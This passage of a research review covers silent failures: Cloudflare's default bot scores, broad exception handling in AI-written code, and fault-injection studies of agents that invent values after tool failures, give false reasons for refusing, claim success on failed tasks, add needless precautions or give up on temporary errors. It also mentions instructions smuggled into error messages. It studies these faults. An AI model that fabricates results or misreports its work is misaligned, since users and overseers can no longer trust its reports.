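Besides bot detection, the crash affected other services that relied on the same software. Most people could not log in through Access, Cloudflare's login service, although those already logged in were unaffected. Failed logins did not give anyone access to a protected application, so in that respect the software failed safely. Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human, didn't load, and without it most customers could not log in to the control panel for their own sites.

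The harm from the older version was harder to recognise. If a shop's bot rule had turned away a real customer, the refusal would have looked deliberate, so neither the customer nor the shop could easily have told that the score was a default.

Zero was not necessarily a good default, even though Cloudflare's engineers preferred the older version during the outage. If the software had given everyone the highest score instead, it would have let in every bot along with real people. A news site might prefer that, but a ticket seller could lose its stock to resellers. An explicit "no score available" would have let each customer decide whether to let the traffic through.

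The comparison has limits, because Cloudflare didn't assign customers to the two versions at random or publish how many used each. The error pages also helped reveal the problem, so the false scores might have lasted longer if every customer had been on the older version. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors reached customers, but Cloudflare didn't separately report when it discovered the zeros.

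Recording the failures also slowed down the responses that did get through. Cloudflare's debugging systems automatically add information to every uncaught error, and with so many errors they used a lot of processing power. The company said it would stop error reports from overwhelming its systems. An invoice service could do this by storing full details for the first few failures of each kind and only counting the rest.

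### Exception handling in code written by language models

Programmers can create a silent substitution in a few lines. In Python, a failed step raises an exception, which stops the program unless a "try-except" block catches it and runs alternative code. If the block catches every kind of exception and returns 0, a missing file, a lost connection and a misspelled variable all produce a 0.

Language models now write much of the world's new code, and some programmers have complained that the models overuse such blocks. *ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2025 post in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the models "mortally terrified of exceptions".

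Jamie Twiss, who runs Carrington Labs, a supplier of credit-risk models to lenders, described a simple test of a related habit in IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. *Les assistants de codage IA sont-ils en train de rendre le code*, a French report, says the company creates and runs AI-written code fully automatically, so nobody is there to spot a made-up value. The test code referred to a table column that didn't exist. No change to the code can supply missing data, so a good answer points out the problem or helps to find its cause. AI Frontier's *GPT-5 Is Getting Worse at Code* (2026) reports that GPT-4 answered well in all ten attempts and GPT-4.1 in nine, while GPT-5 gave a plausible but wrong solution every time. The test covered one problem with ten attempts per model, and OpenAI has since replaced all three models. Still, the result shows that a more capable model can be worse at reporting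 missing data.

Parris (2026), in *AIRA*, used an automatic scanner to look for patterns that hide failures in 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human-written files, matched by language and size. It found 0.435 serious problems per AI file and 0.242 per human file. Exception handling accounted for much of the gap, with 263 findings in the AI files and 185 in the human files. The two groups were about equal on scattered fallbacks (33 and 35), and the human files had more findings for unsupervised background tasks (96 against 80).

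The larger study didn't match files by what the code was for. If agents more often write code that calls web services, their files will contain more exception handlers for that reason alone. In an earlier comparison of 600 files, the AI files had only 1.3 times as many serious problems. That comparison found no gap in Python, whereas the larger study found a wider gap in Python than in the other two languages. This evidence makes a higher rate of bad exception handling in AI-written code plausible, but 1.8 is not a dependable estimate of the ratio.

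A second model may not catch the problem in review. Parris had a language model examine three files in which the scanner had marked 22 checks as failed, and the model marked 17 of those as passed. Some of the scanner's findings may have been harmless, but the model found no problems in two of the files.

Luo and colleagues tested eight newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 200 pairs of programming tasks. The two versions in each pair differed in a single fact, such as whether the surrounding code already ruled out a certain failure, making further protection unnecessary. Each model attempted each version three times. Even when the decisive fact was clearly visible, the models took unnecessary precautions, from 11.2% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 58.7% for Claude Opus 5.

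Most of these precautions were things like repeated tests and needless backups. Only 7 of the 200 pairs dealt with broad exception handling or silent defaults around data whose format the program controlled, and another 11 with checks for values that could not occur. But the models were notably unresponsive in this area. Across the 50 pairs where the failure could not happen, the average rate of unnecessary protection fell only from 39.2% to 30.2% when the evidence was present.

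An unnecessary default can do harm later. Suppose an earlier step guarantees that every invoice has a total, and a model still adds "if the total is missing, use 0". The line does nothing until a programmer changes the earlier step and breaks the guarantee. The company then starts recording zeros, whereas without the line the program would have crashed during the next test. Ordinary tests may not reveal the line, since 92.7% of the runs with unnecessary precautions passed theirs. The 20 developers in the study did notice such work when they looked, and would have accepted 38% of these results unchanged, compared with 78% of the others.

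Not every model catches too many exceptions. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) examined 450 model-written scripts for construction-site safety, and the models whose scripts ran most reliably were less likely to include error handling. GPT-4o-Mini, an older small model, was one of them, and 94.7% of its scripts ran. A safety script with no handlers could stop at the first faulty reading, so the number of try-except blocks is a poor measure of quality, which depends on what the program does after it catches an exception.

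Agents can also substitute invented data for computed results. In *PRBench* (2026), a test in which agents reproduce the results of physics papers, several agents wrote a plausible simulation, ran into errors or slow calculations, and then produced correctly formatted output files with invented data. In one task, the plotting program bypassed the simulation and drew exponential curves with hard-coded decay constants. Some of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude. *DSAEval* (2026) found a similar fault in data analysis, where agents' final reports included results that no code had produced.

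### Does training reward code that runs?

Parris proposes that training causes the habit. People who rate a model's code see a crash immediately but may not notice a wrong value, so training favours code that appears to work. According to AI Frontier's summary, Twiss attributes the habit to newer models having learned from whether users accepted their suggestions.

The effect of training depends on what the grader checks. In the missing-column example, a grader might give 1 point if the code finishes and 0 if it crashes. Invented data then earns 1 and an honest error earns 0, so training makes invention more likely. If the grader also compares the output with the correct values, both earn 0 and training favours neither. Training favours the honest error only if the grader gives points for it.

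*Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) suggests that a habit can survive without being rewarded. In its experiments, agents that took unnecessary precautions succeeded as often as those that didn't. GRPO, a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task and learns only from differences in their rewards. If four attempts each earn 1, the model learns nothing from the needless precautions that two of them took. The finding doesn't transfer directly to exception handlers, which are part of the code, because almost all the cases studied involved choices that left the program's files unchanged, such as repeating a test.

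Models could also have learned the habit from code written by people. The human-written files in Parris's study had 185 exception-handling findings, and Yuan and colleagues had found error handlers in widely used software that ignored errors years before models wrote software. Imitation would explain why models do this at all, but not why they would do it more than people.

A direct test would compare the same model before and after training on human feedback, which Parris names as a next step. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examines whether models follow what they believe graders reward, and one choice it gives them is between a try-except block with a fallback and code that fails fast. This can show whether a model tailors its code to a grader, but not how it acquired its usual style. The training explanation is reasonable but so far unproven. Whether or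 not it is correct, a company can protect itself by running AI-written code on a file with a missing column and checking that the code reports the gap.

### When a default is acceptable

A default value can be better than a missing value or a halt if its effect is limited, people know in which direction it errs, and it stays labeled as a default.

Suppose the company wants to forecast how much cash it needs to pay the day's 10,000 invoices. The 9,500 readable ones total 11.4 million euros, an average of 1,200 each. If contracts cap every invoice at 5,000 euros and there are no credit notes, the other 500 add between 0 and 2.5 million. Entering 0 for each gives a forecast of 11.4 million, which is never too high, and entering 5,000 gives 13.9 million, which is never too low. A treasurer who must not run out of cash can safely use the higher figure. Entering the average gives 12.0 million,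 which is probably closer but could be too high or too low, because unreadable invoices may differ from readable ones.

None of these defaults is suitable for paying the suppliers. Using an average of 1,200 euros might give a nearly correct forecast but make almost every individual payment wrong. The reader often has no information about how its output will be used, so it should leave the value blank and let the forecasting program fill it in.

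Cloudflare's default of zero failed this test because its effect depended on each customer's rules. Keeping the previous feature file would have worked better. Cloudflare refreshes the file every few minutes to keep up with new bots, so a slightly old one would mainly miss the newest bots, and the engineers ended the main outage by restoring an earlier version. But the harm stays limited only while the file is fairly recent, and without an alert that it is out of date, the software could still be using it a month later.

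A yes-or-no mark for estimates is of little use when programs combine many numbers. If 5% of invoice amounts are estimates, scattered at random, a sum of 100 amounts has a 99.4% chance of including at least one, so nearly every sum would be labelled "contains estimates". The label should therefore give the quantity, as in "12.0 million euros, of which 0.6 million estimated". Every program that passes the figure on also has to keep the label. If one stores only the 12.0 million, anyone who uses the figure after that can't tell that part of it is estimated.

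## Do AI agents report a failed tool call?

A try-except block that returns 0 does so every time, and a programmer can find it by reading the code. An agent's response to a failed tool is harder to predict because the model generates a new one in each run. When a lookup fails, the model can tell the user about the failure or write a plausible number, and either response looks like a finished answer. In the autumn of 2026, several research groups measured how often each happens using fault injection, which means making a tool fail on purpose and recording what the agent does next.

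### What counts as an honest report

For a tool call, a signalled failure is usually one with an error status. After an unsignalled failure the status reports success, and the agent has to infer the failure from the content. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, give the example of a user who asks for a bank balance. The tool returns the status "ok", but the balance field contains the characters "#Zx!!". They sort the possible answers into four kinds:

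| Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Honest report | The account service returned something unreadable, so there is no balance to give |
| Fabrication | The balance is $4,182.30 (or: the balance is #Zx!!) |
| Unfaithful refusal | Access to account balances is not permitted |
| Hedged answer | The balance seems to be #Zx!!, but that may be corrupted |

An unfaithful refusal withholds the value but gives a false reason. If the agent claims it isn't permitted to look up a balance, which is the tool's purpose, a user who believes it will ask for permission instead of reporting a broken service. Sethi and colleagues count both fabrications and unfaithful refusals as dishonest, whether or not there was any intention to deceive. Their fabrications include both invented values, such as $4,182.30, and repeated garbled output, such as "#Zx!!", although a reader can recognize only the garbled output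 as wrong.

Most of the tool failures that people report are explicit errors. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) collected discussions of problems from 1,774 public projects that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. A language model classified them, and 10,393 of the 14,829 failures it found (70%) were explicit errors. The true share is probably lower, because people can only report failures they notice. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) sent requests with plausible mistakes, such as a wrongly named search filter, to 15 public research databases. Eleven answered at least one such request with a success status and a result that didn't fit the request. One count was 691 times too large because the database had ignored the filter.

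### Error statuses and wrong values

Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 requests for values that only a tool could supply, such as a stock count or a blood test result. The model had to call the tool, and every call returned the same unusable response, so an honest report was the only correct answer. The main results cover the 688 requests that fell within the tool's stated purpose. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with standing instructions to base its answer on the value the tool returned, and a larger Gemini model judged the answers. Overall, 14.1% were dishonest, but the rate varied widely with the kind of failure:

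| What the tool returned | Status | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 0% |
| Timeout | error | 0% |
| Response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Needed field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Outdated or unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| Unreadable characters | ok | 23.3% |
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |

Each row covers 86 answers. None of the 172 answers in the first two rows was dishonest, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.7%. The last row probably overstates the danger, because an answer that repeats "[REDACTED]" counts as a fabrication but would mislead few readers.

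Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, measured an earlier step, whether the agent treats the result as a problem at all. Six models worked through 24 multi-step tasks in simulated systems for uses such as file storage, travel booking and share trading. The study tested four types of fault. Three of them (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter) produced an error message. The fourth let the call succeed but changed the result, such as by moving a number by 20 to 60% or dropping an item from a list. Each fault happened once per run. A judge model then read the agent's next message without being told whether there had been a fault.

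Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message, 58.8% of runs with a changed value, and 26.8% of runs in which the call had worked. If agents raise false alarms at that last rate whatever the tool returns, they detected about 88% of the error messages and about 44% of the changed values (for changed values, (58.8 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44).

Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error channel, the part of a response that announces an error, than to the content. Detection rates for the three kinds of error message were within a point of each other, although each kind called for a different next step. A model can recognise an error message just by reading it, but to recognise a wrong value it has to compare the value with something else, such as the size of a fuel tank or an earlier version of a list, which is sometimes unavailable. *SSCBench* (2026),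 a study of how to interpret fault-injection tests, points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even if later tool results exposed the error in only one of them. The 58.8% therefore depends partly on how often Kraishan's tasks provided such evidence.

Both studies also changed the response's content along with its status. The error responses contained no value, while most of the faulty "ok" responses had something in its place. In Sethi and colleagues' table, the two "ok" responses with no value, one cut off and one empty, led to dishonest answers only 3.5% and 8.1% of the time. Much of the gap between 0% and 45.3% may therefore come from giving the model something to repeat.

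Dip and colleagues ran a test that helps separate the two effects by combining a value with a warning. Their agents had to count the catalogue records that matched several conditions, and the catalogue returned wrong counts with a success status. When the harness detected a wrong count and attached a warning, seven openly available models still reported the count in 64.4% of those runs. A warning next to a number seems to be a much weaker signal than an error with no number. A tool that detects a bad value should therefore leave the value out as well as set the error field.

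### Partial data that looks complete

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks that used real files and databases and a small local web server. Each task took several steps and had a second route to the answer, so an agent could recover from a fault. The researchers injected nine kinds of fault and graded the final answers against the correct ones. Across 2,100 faulted runs with four models, 45.6% of answers were correct, 37.1% were honest failures, and 17.3% were fabrications, defined as wrong or unsupported values stated as fact.

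The worst fault was a result with part of the data missing, which led to fabrication in 38.3% of runs. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent correctly added up those rows but reported the sum, $32,000, as total revenue. The correct total was $48,750. The 38.3% may be too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it was triggered, for instance when the result had only one row.

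Agents fabricated in 15.3% of runs where permission was denied and 13.2% of runs where the tool required a login. To check whether the content of the response caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, making the same calls fail at the same points and varying only the response. Agents fabricated after 35.2% of partial results, about 20% of empty ones and 16.0% of explicit denials.

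They call the mechanism silent ingestion because the agent accepts the faulty data immediately and bases its answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs with partial or malformed data, the agent repeated the faulty call at most once. They also cite as evidence that agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that retried at most once. That comparison is less convincing because a partial result never visibly fails, so all the runs with partial results fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. In the runs where access was denied, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

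### The same error in a different part of the conversation

Even an accurate error message can have different effects depending on where the harness puts it. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested this with 13 open models, most of them small enough to run on one machine. A harness normally leaves an error in the tool's result. In their first alternative, it deleted the failed call and restated the error in a note at the end of the user's request. The correct next action was to repeat the call after a temporary error, and to stop and tell the user after a permanent one. The table shows how often four of the models did this:

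| Model | Repeats after temporary error: in tool result | Same error in a note | Stops after permanent error: in tool result | Same error in a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 100% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 32% | 92% | 100% | 100% |

When the error appeared in the tool's result, most models gave up on calls that would have worked on a retry. The note fixed that, but it also made two of the small models keep calling after permanent errors. The error's position may not be the only cause of these differences, since the note also stated outright that the last call had failed.

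A second experiment kept the note's wording the same, including a statement that the error was permanent and an instruction to inform the user. Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 2% of cases when the harness deleted the failed call and added the note to the original request, and in 100% when the harness kept the failed call and put the note in a new user message after it. It had stopped in 95% of cases with no note, so adding the note to the original request was worse than leaving it out. Stronger wording didn't help the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. It stopped in 0 of 60 cases when ordered not to call any tool again, but in 59 of 60 with a new user message.

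A documented outcome can therefore have almost no effect even when it is true, specific and present in the text the model receives. However, no single placement was best for every model, and without the two Llama models, the average difference between the two positions was close to zero. Woo and colleagues also warn of two risks. Models give user messages more authority than tool results, so an attacker could hide instructions in an error message that the harness then repeats as a user message. A note that recommends a retry could also make an agent pay a bill twice.

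### Inventing a result after a clear error

Sethi and colleagues found no fabrication after signalled failures when they used their standard instructions. Kaynar and colleagues, however, found fabrication in 11% to 15% of runs after timeouts, network errors, missing files and refused access, and in 16% after the explicit denials in their follow-up experiment. Several differences between the studies could explain why their results differ.

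Kaynar and colleagues count any wrong value stated as fact as fabrication, even when an agent finds another route to the data and then makes an arithmetic mistake. They also ran the tasks without faults, but they don't report how often agents gave wrong answers in those runs, so readers can't subtract ordinary mistakes from the fabrication rate. Some of the answers must still be inventions, because fabrication after denied permission fell from 15% to 6% when the researchers told agents to report unavailable data and never to make up a value. That instruction would do little to prevent arithmetic mistakes.

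Fabrication rates also varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, fabricated after 33% of the explicit denials, and DeepSeek-V4 after none. The other two models, Llama-3.1-70B and Claude Haiku 4.5, must then have averaged about 15%, so Llama-3.1-8B alone doesn't account for the result.

The difference in tasks probably matters most. Sethi and colleagues asked for a single value with no other source, so reporting the error honestly completed the task. Kaynar's agents had up to 20 steps and other files to search, and their task was still unfinished after the error. Woo and colleagues saw the same thing in a small trial of a real programming agent, Qwen Code. It had to fetch data, write a results file and test it, but the data service refused access every time. Qwen3-8B wrote a results file in two of six runs and Qwen3-32B in three of six, although neither had any data to put in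 it. In two runs the agent reported the refusal in its closing message but left the made-up file where the next program could read it. When the harness repeated the error in a new user message with an instruction to tell the user, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs and wrote no file.

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) uses 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken or missing tools. It describes a similar case, in which an agent that can't download a file invents the contents, saves them under the expected name and reports success. The 0% rate thus seems to apply to simple lookups, and it isn't safe to assume the same rate for an agent that has to deliver a file.

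### Allowing "failed" as an answer

Sethi and colleagues reduced dishonest answers from 97 to 6 of the 688 (14.1% to 0.87%) by adding a short instruction. It required the model to begin its answer with either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED`, and to choose FAILED whenever the tool had not returned a usable value. Instructions that only told the model to verify the tool's response helped less. Adding them to the standard instructions left 6.5% of answers dishonest, and using them in place of the order to rely on the tool left 4.5%. The researchers' explanation is that a model will answer if it is ordered to and has no approved alternative. None of the nine widely used agent frameworks the researchers examined tells the model what to do when a tool fails.

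The explanation is plausible and matches the effect of output formats that have no place for a failure. But besides naming an alternative, the instruction made the model decide before writing its answer and listed the kinds of response that count as failed, such as empty results, redacted values and unreadable text. The list closely matches the failures in the test. The researchers chose the wording using half of the 16 subject areas and confirmed it on the other half, but both halves contained the same eight kinds of failure. Failures of a kind that isn't on the list might go unreported more often.

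The line was also less effective with other standing instructions. With those of CrewAI, a popular framework for building agents, the dishonest rate on the second half fell from 28.3% to 6.1%. An advantage of the line is that a program can read it. More than 99.6% of the answers marked FAILED were honest reports. Almost half of the answers without the line were fabrications, so a receiving program should treat a missing line as a failure.

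Kraishan tested a different instruction, which told the agent to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. This did not improve detection of changed values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. Kraishan tested only one pair of models, Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, so the result may not hold for others.

The evidence available to the model explains the difference better than the lack of a named alternative, which can't be the full explanation because plain verification more than halved the dishonest answers in Sethi's test. Anyone can see that "#Zx!!" isn't a balance, but a total that is 20% too high usually looks normal. Similarly, the honesty instruction in Kaynar's study helped after denied permission, but after partial results the fabrication rate was 40% with it and 38% without.

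Dip and colleagues tested a warning and permission to give no count, separately and together, on seven open models. With a faulty catalogue and neither measure, the models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. The rate was 73.3% when they were allowed to answer "cannot be determined" and 70.1% when they got a warning based on a consistency check. With both, it fell to 18.2%, though it ranged from 0% for one model to 59% for another. The agents needed both a sign that something had failed and an acceptable way to say so.

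A second model can look for signs that the first one missed. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, that reviews each step once an error has appeared and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, ordinary code also checks whether the main figures appear in any tool result and recalculates sums and averages. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With Claude Haiku 4.5, however, correct answers fell by 5.7 points.

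The monitor had the least effect on partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs, it never intervened because no error had appeared. The checks on the final answer can't catch such cases either, because $32,000 is the sum of the rows the agent received. A check would need outside information, such as the number of rows in the full table.

### False alarms on working tools

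Sethi and colleagues don't report any test of the OK or FAILED line on a working tool. Every response in their benchmark was unusable, so a model that wrote FAILED every time would have achieved a perfect score. It is therefore unknown how often the line makes a model reject good values, which matters because most calls succeed. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 500 of them return one of the failures in Sethi's test, and the line works as well as it did there. It would prevent about 66 dishonest answers. If it also made the model reject 1% of the 9,500 good values, 95 correct answers would be lost. The line would be worth using if a dishonest answer leads to a wrong payment and a lost answer takes a clerk five minutes to deal with, but not if the two do about equal harm.

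The nearest evidence comes from Dip and colleagues, who ran their agents on a working catalogue as well as a faulty one. Permission to answer "cannot be determined" did not make the open models less accurate. They gave correct counts in 86.1% of runs with it and 84.9% without it. For three newer models from the GPT-5.6 family, accuracy on the working catalogue fell from 92.1% to 78.7% with both the warnings and the permission. The permission doesn't seem to have caused the drop, because accuracy was even lower, at 71.8%, with the warnings alone.

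Another version of the experiment shows that a test with only broken tools can mislead. The researchers told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves. Wrong answers fell to 4.5% in the faulty runs, but on the working catalogue the models gave the correct count in only 20.4% of runs, apparently because they now mostly declined to answer.

Giving an agent the option to report failure can also make it give up too early. In *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), agents filed an issue and wrote a report in GitLab, a system for managing software projects, while some requests failed. An agent that tried to finish too soon got either a neutral reminder to take one more turn or more detailed advice, which ended with an instruction to report the task as incomplete if any step remained blocked. GPT-4o mini, an older small model, completed 142 of 216 runs with the neutral reminder and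 124 with the advice. In 20 cases, it succeeded with the reminder but failed with the advice. All 20 involved a limit on the rate of requests, which lasted one or five seconds. The agent only had to wait, but it stopped calling tools and reported that the limit had blocked it.

Those reports were honest, but the agent could have done the work. The advice also contained a list of unfinished steps and several prohibitions, so the final instruction may not have been the cause. One precaution is to let the harness handle short waits and retries, and to offer the model the failure option only after those run out. Another is to tell the model which errors are temporary, as in Woo's notes.

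### Results on newer models

The main fault-injection studies tested mostly small or older models. Sethi and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash for their main results and repeated some comparisons on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models. Kraishan tested six versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Woo and colleagues used open models with between 3 and 70 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4, the most reliable model in Kaynar's study, fabricated in 5.5% of runs, but it did so after 27.2% of partial results.

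Greater capability hasn't reliably solved the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from faults almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (62.9% of runs compared with 67.6%) but fabricated more than three times as often. Iannillo and colleagues tested the two gpt-oss models on tools with injected faults, and the 120-billion-parameter model lost just as big a share of its score as the 20-billion-parameter one.

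The evidence on reasoning is mixed. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Kraishan found that models trained for extended reasoning treated faulty results as problems 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often and recovered about equally often. The two findings may be compatible, because Kraishan's judge read only the agent's visible text after the fault. If a model identified the problem only in its private reasoning and then changed course, the judge would count the problem as unnoticed.

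Dip and colleagues provide the best evidence on stronger models. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4% of runs on the faulty catalogue, more than the related models Terra (62.3%) and Luna (59.0%), although it was the most accurate of the three when the catalogue worked. With a warning, Sol's rate fell to 11.3%, while Terra's was 53.9% and Luna's 63.2%. The researchers could not publish the logs of these runs, so the reason for these differences is unclear.

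Gupta's study tests an even newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, and measures whether it finishes the task. In one set of experiments, GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model finished the task in every observed case where recovery was possible, with or without advice. In another, GPT-6.1 Sol did worse with the advice in 17 of 215 pairs of runs and better in none. All 17 involved bursts of server errors. None of these studies measured how often GPT-6.1 Sol invents a value after a failed call.

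A company that wants to use such a model can check this with a small test, replacing one of its tools with a stand-in. The stand-in returns the correct value in most runs, and in the rest it returns each of the eight responses in Sethi's table and a partial result with plausible figures. Without the correct values, the company can't distinguish an agent that reports failures from one that has stopped answering.

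## False reports of success and how to check them

An agent can misreport a whole task as well as a single tool call. False success is a claim to have completed a task when the state of the world shows otherwise. Suppose the invoice agent ends its run with "all 10,000 totals extracted", but the payment program's table has only 9,500 rows. The agent may never have opened the last 500 files, even if it invented no numbers and met no errors. Requiring every run to end with an outcome doesn't prevent this, because a false "all done" also meets that requirement.

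### How often failed runs end in a claim of success

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) measured false success in two collections of agent runs. The larger has 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, in which agents from eight model families serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. The benchmark compares the state at the end of each run with the state the task required, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent reports. By this measure, 1,730 runs failed.

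Advani sorted the failures by the wording of the closing message. "Your refund has been processed" counted as false success, and "I'm unable to process this" as honest failure. Messages that matched both patterns or neither counted as ambiguous. In a hand check of 200 runs, the human and automatic labels agreed 91.5% of the time.

The other collection comes from AppWorld, where agents use simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps. When they finish, they write "success" or "fail" in a status field. The collection contains 1,879 failed runs by agents built on four older model families.

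| Setting | Failed runs | False success | Honest failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Shop | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Phone company | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| Personal apps | 1,879 | 76% | 24% | none |

These figures are shares of failures, but someone who reads "success" wants to know how often that report is false. In customer service, the 616 false successes made up about 7% of the runs that either succeeded or falsely claimed to. In AppWorld, the agents in the table wrote "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those entries (71%) were false.

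The phone company's rate of false successes may be low because the simulated customer can check the state independently, which makes a false claim easier to contradict. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because it rests on one setting with 15 false successes and the tasks also differ in other ways.

The share of failures that models reported as successes also varied widely, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview. The Qwen model reasons at length before it answers, but it tended to reason that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

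### A status field that always reads "success"

Advani had to exclude two of the four agent designs in AppWorld's outputs because they wrote "success" 2,602 times and never wrote "fail", regardless of the actual outcome. The other two designs used the same model families and wrote "fail" 454 times, so the models could report failure.

If "success" is the only value an agent can record for a finished run, the entry shows only that the agent reached its last step. When 30% of finished runs succeed, a run marked "success" still has a 30% chance of having succeeded. A company can test its agent for this fault by giving it 100 impossible tasks, such as refunding an order that doesn't exist, and counting how often it reports failure.

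### Judges that read the transcript

Many companies have a second language model read the transcript and judge whether the agent did its job. Advani tested how well five such judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, could tell false successes from real ones. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

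No judge scored above 0.64 under any instructions, and showing the judges the full list of actions that the task required didn't help. Four of the five did better when Advani deleted the agent's closing message, which suggests that the message misled them. When Advani compared false successes with honestly reported failures, the scores dropped to between 0.18 and 0.30. Both kinds of run had failed, so a judge that ignored the wording would have scored about 0.5, but these judges gave agents credit for sounding confident.

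A much simpler program did better. It weights each word and pair of words in the closing message, based on runs whose outcome is known, and scored 0.85 on tasks absent from its training data. A version that never saw the closing message did almost as well, so the program probably wasn't just rediscovering the labels, which also came from that message. The program needs separate training for each setting. It scored about 0.69 when trained on airline tasks and tested on shop tasks, or the reverse, and needed 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting to get back to 0.83.

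Advani also reports that someone who reviews the most suspicious 10% of runs would find 72% of false successes if a classifier ranked the runs, and 13% if the best judge did. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 45% of the judge's test runs but about 7% of the classifier's. At a rate of 45%, the top 10% of runs can contain at most 22% of the false successes, even if the judge ranks them perfectly.

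The AppWorld comparison, in which the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54, is even weaker evidence because every run had failed. Advani asked the judges whether the agent had completed its task. The right answer was always no, so a perfect judge would have scored about 0.5. The customer-service scores are still good evidence against judges of that generation, though newer judges may do better.

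The more direct method is to check the database for the refund. Tau2-bench can do this because its makers know what each task should change in the database. A company that gets a new question from a customer doesn't know the right answer in advance, but it can sometimes prove that an answer is wrong.

### Services that hide a faulty request

Dip and colleagues built checks of this kind. In their survey of public research services, 11 of the 15 had answered at least one faulty request as if it were valid, and the mistakes they hid were of three kinds:

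| Mistake in the request | Services that hid it | What they returned |
|---|---|---|
| Misnamed filter | 10 of 15 | The count without any filter |
| More records per page than allowed | 6 of 14 | Fewer records, with no warning |
| Typing error in a filter's value | 3 of 14 | The count without that filter |

The largest error came from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like molecules, which returned 2,921,148 instead of 4,225. iNaturalist, which collects wildlife sightings, returned 18,185 instead of 11,212. The smaller error is probably more dangerous because few people would question it.

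The researchers chose these mistakes themselves, so the survey shows how services treat them but not how often agents make them. Five services rejected misnamed filters with an error, which shows that the fault is avoidable.

### Checking a count by splitting it

Suppose an agent asks how many invoices from supplier A are unpaid, and the true answer is 60 out of 400. Each of A's invoices either is unpaid or isn't. If B stands for "unpaid" and N for the number of matching invoices, then

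N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A).

The harness can test this with two extra queries, one for the other invoices and one for all invoices. A working service returns 60 unpaid invoices, 340 others and 400 in all, and 60 + 340 = 400. If the service ignores the payment filter, it returns 400 every time. Since 400 + 400 is not 400, the test proves there is a fault, but it doesn't show that the correct answer is 60.

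The harness has to repeat the test for each condition. Suppose a company has 10,000 invoices, 900 of them unpaid, and the service ignores the supplier filter. If the harness splits supplier A's invoices by payment status, the service returns 900 unpaid, 9,100 paid and 10,000 in total, which add up correctly. The fault shows only when the harness splits the unpaid invoices by supplier. The service then returns 900 for A, 900 for all other suppliers and 900 in total, although the first two counts add up to 1,800.

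### Evidence, permission and enforcement

Dip and colleagues used this check to separate three things a harness can provide: evidence that a count is wrong, permission to answer "cannot be determined", and enforcement, where the harness controls what happens to a failed count. Their enforcing harness, SilentGuard, repeats a call that fails the check and, if the repeat also fails, removes the count before it reaches the model. It accepts only counts that have passed the check, and after rejecting two that have not, it returns "cannot be determined" itself.

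The table adds SilentGuard to the earlier comparison of warnings and permission on seven open models. The first two columns of figures are for a faulty catalogue, and the last is for a working one.

| What the harness provides | Wrong count | No count given | Correct when the catalogue works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Permission | 73.3% | 10.3% | 86.1% |
| Evidence, as a warning | 70.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
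| Evidence and permission | 18.2% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
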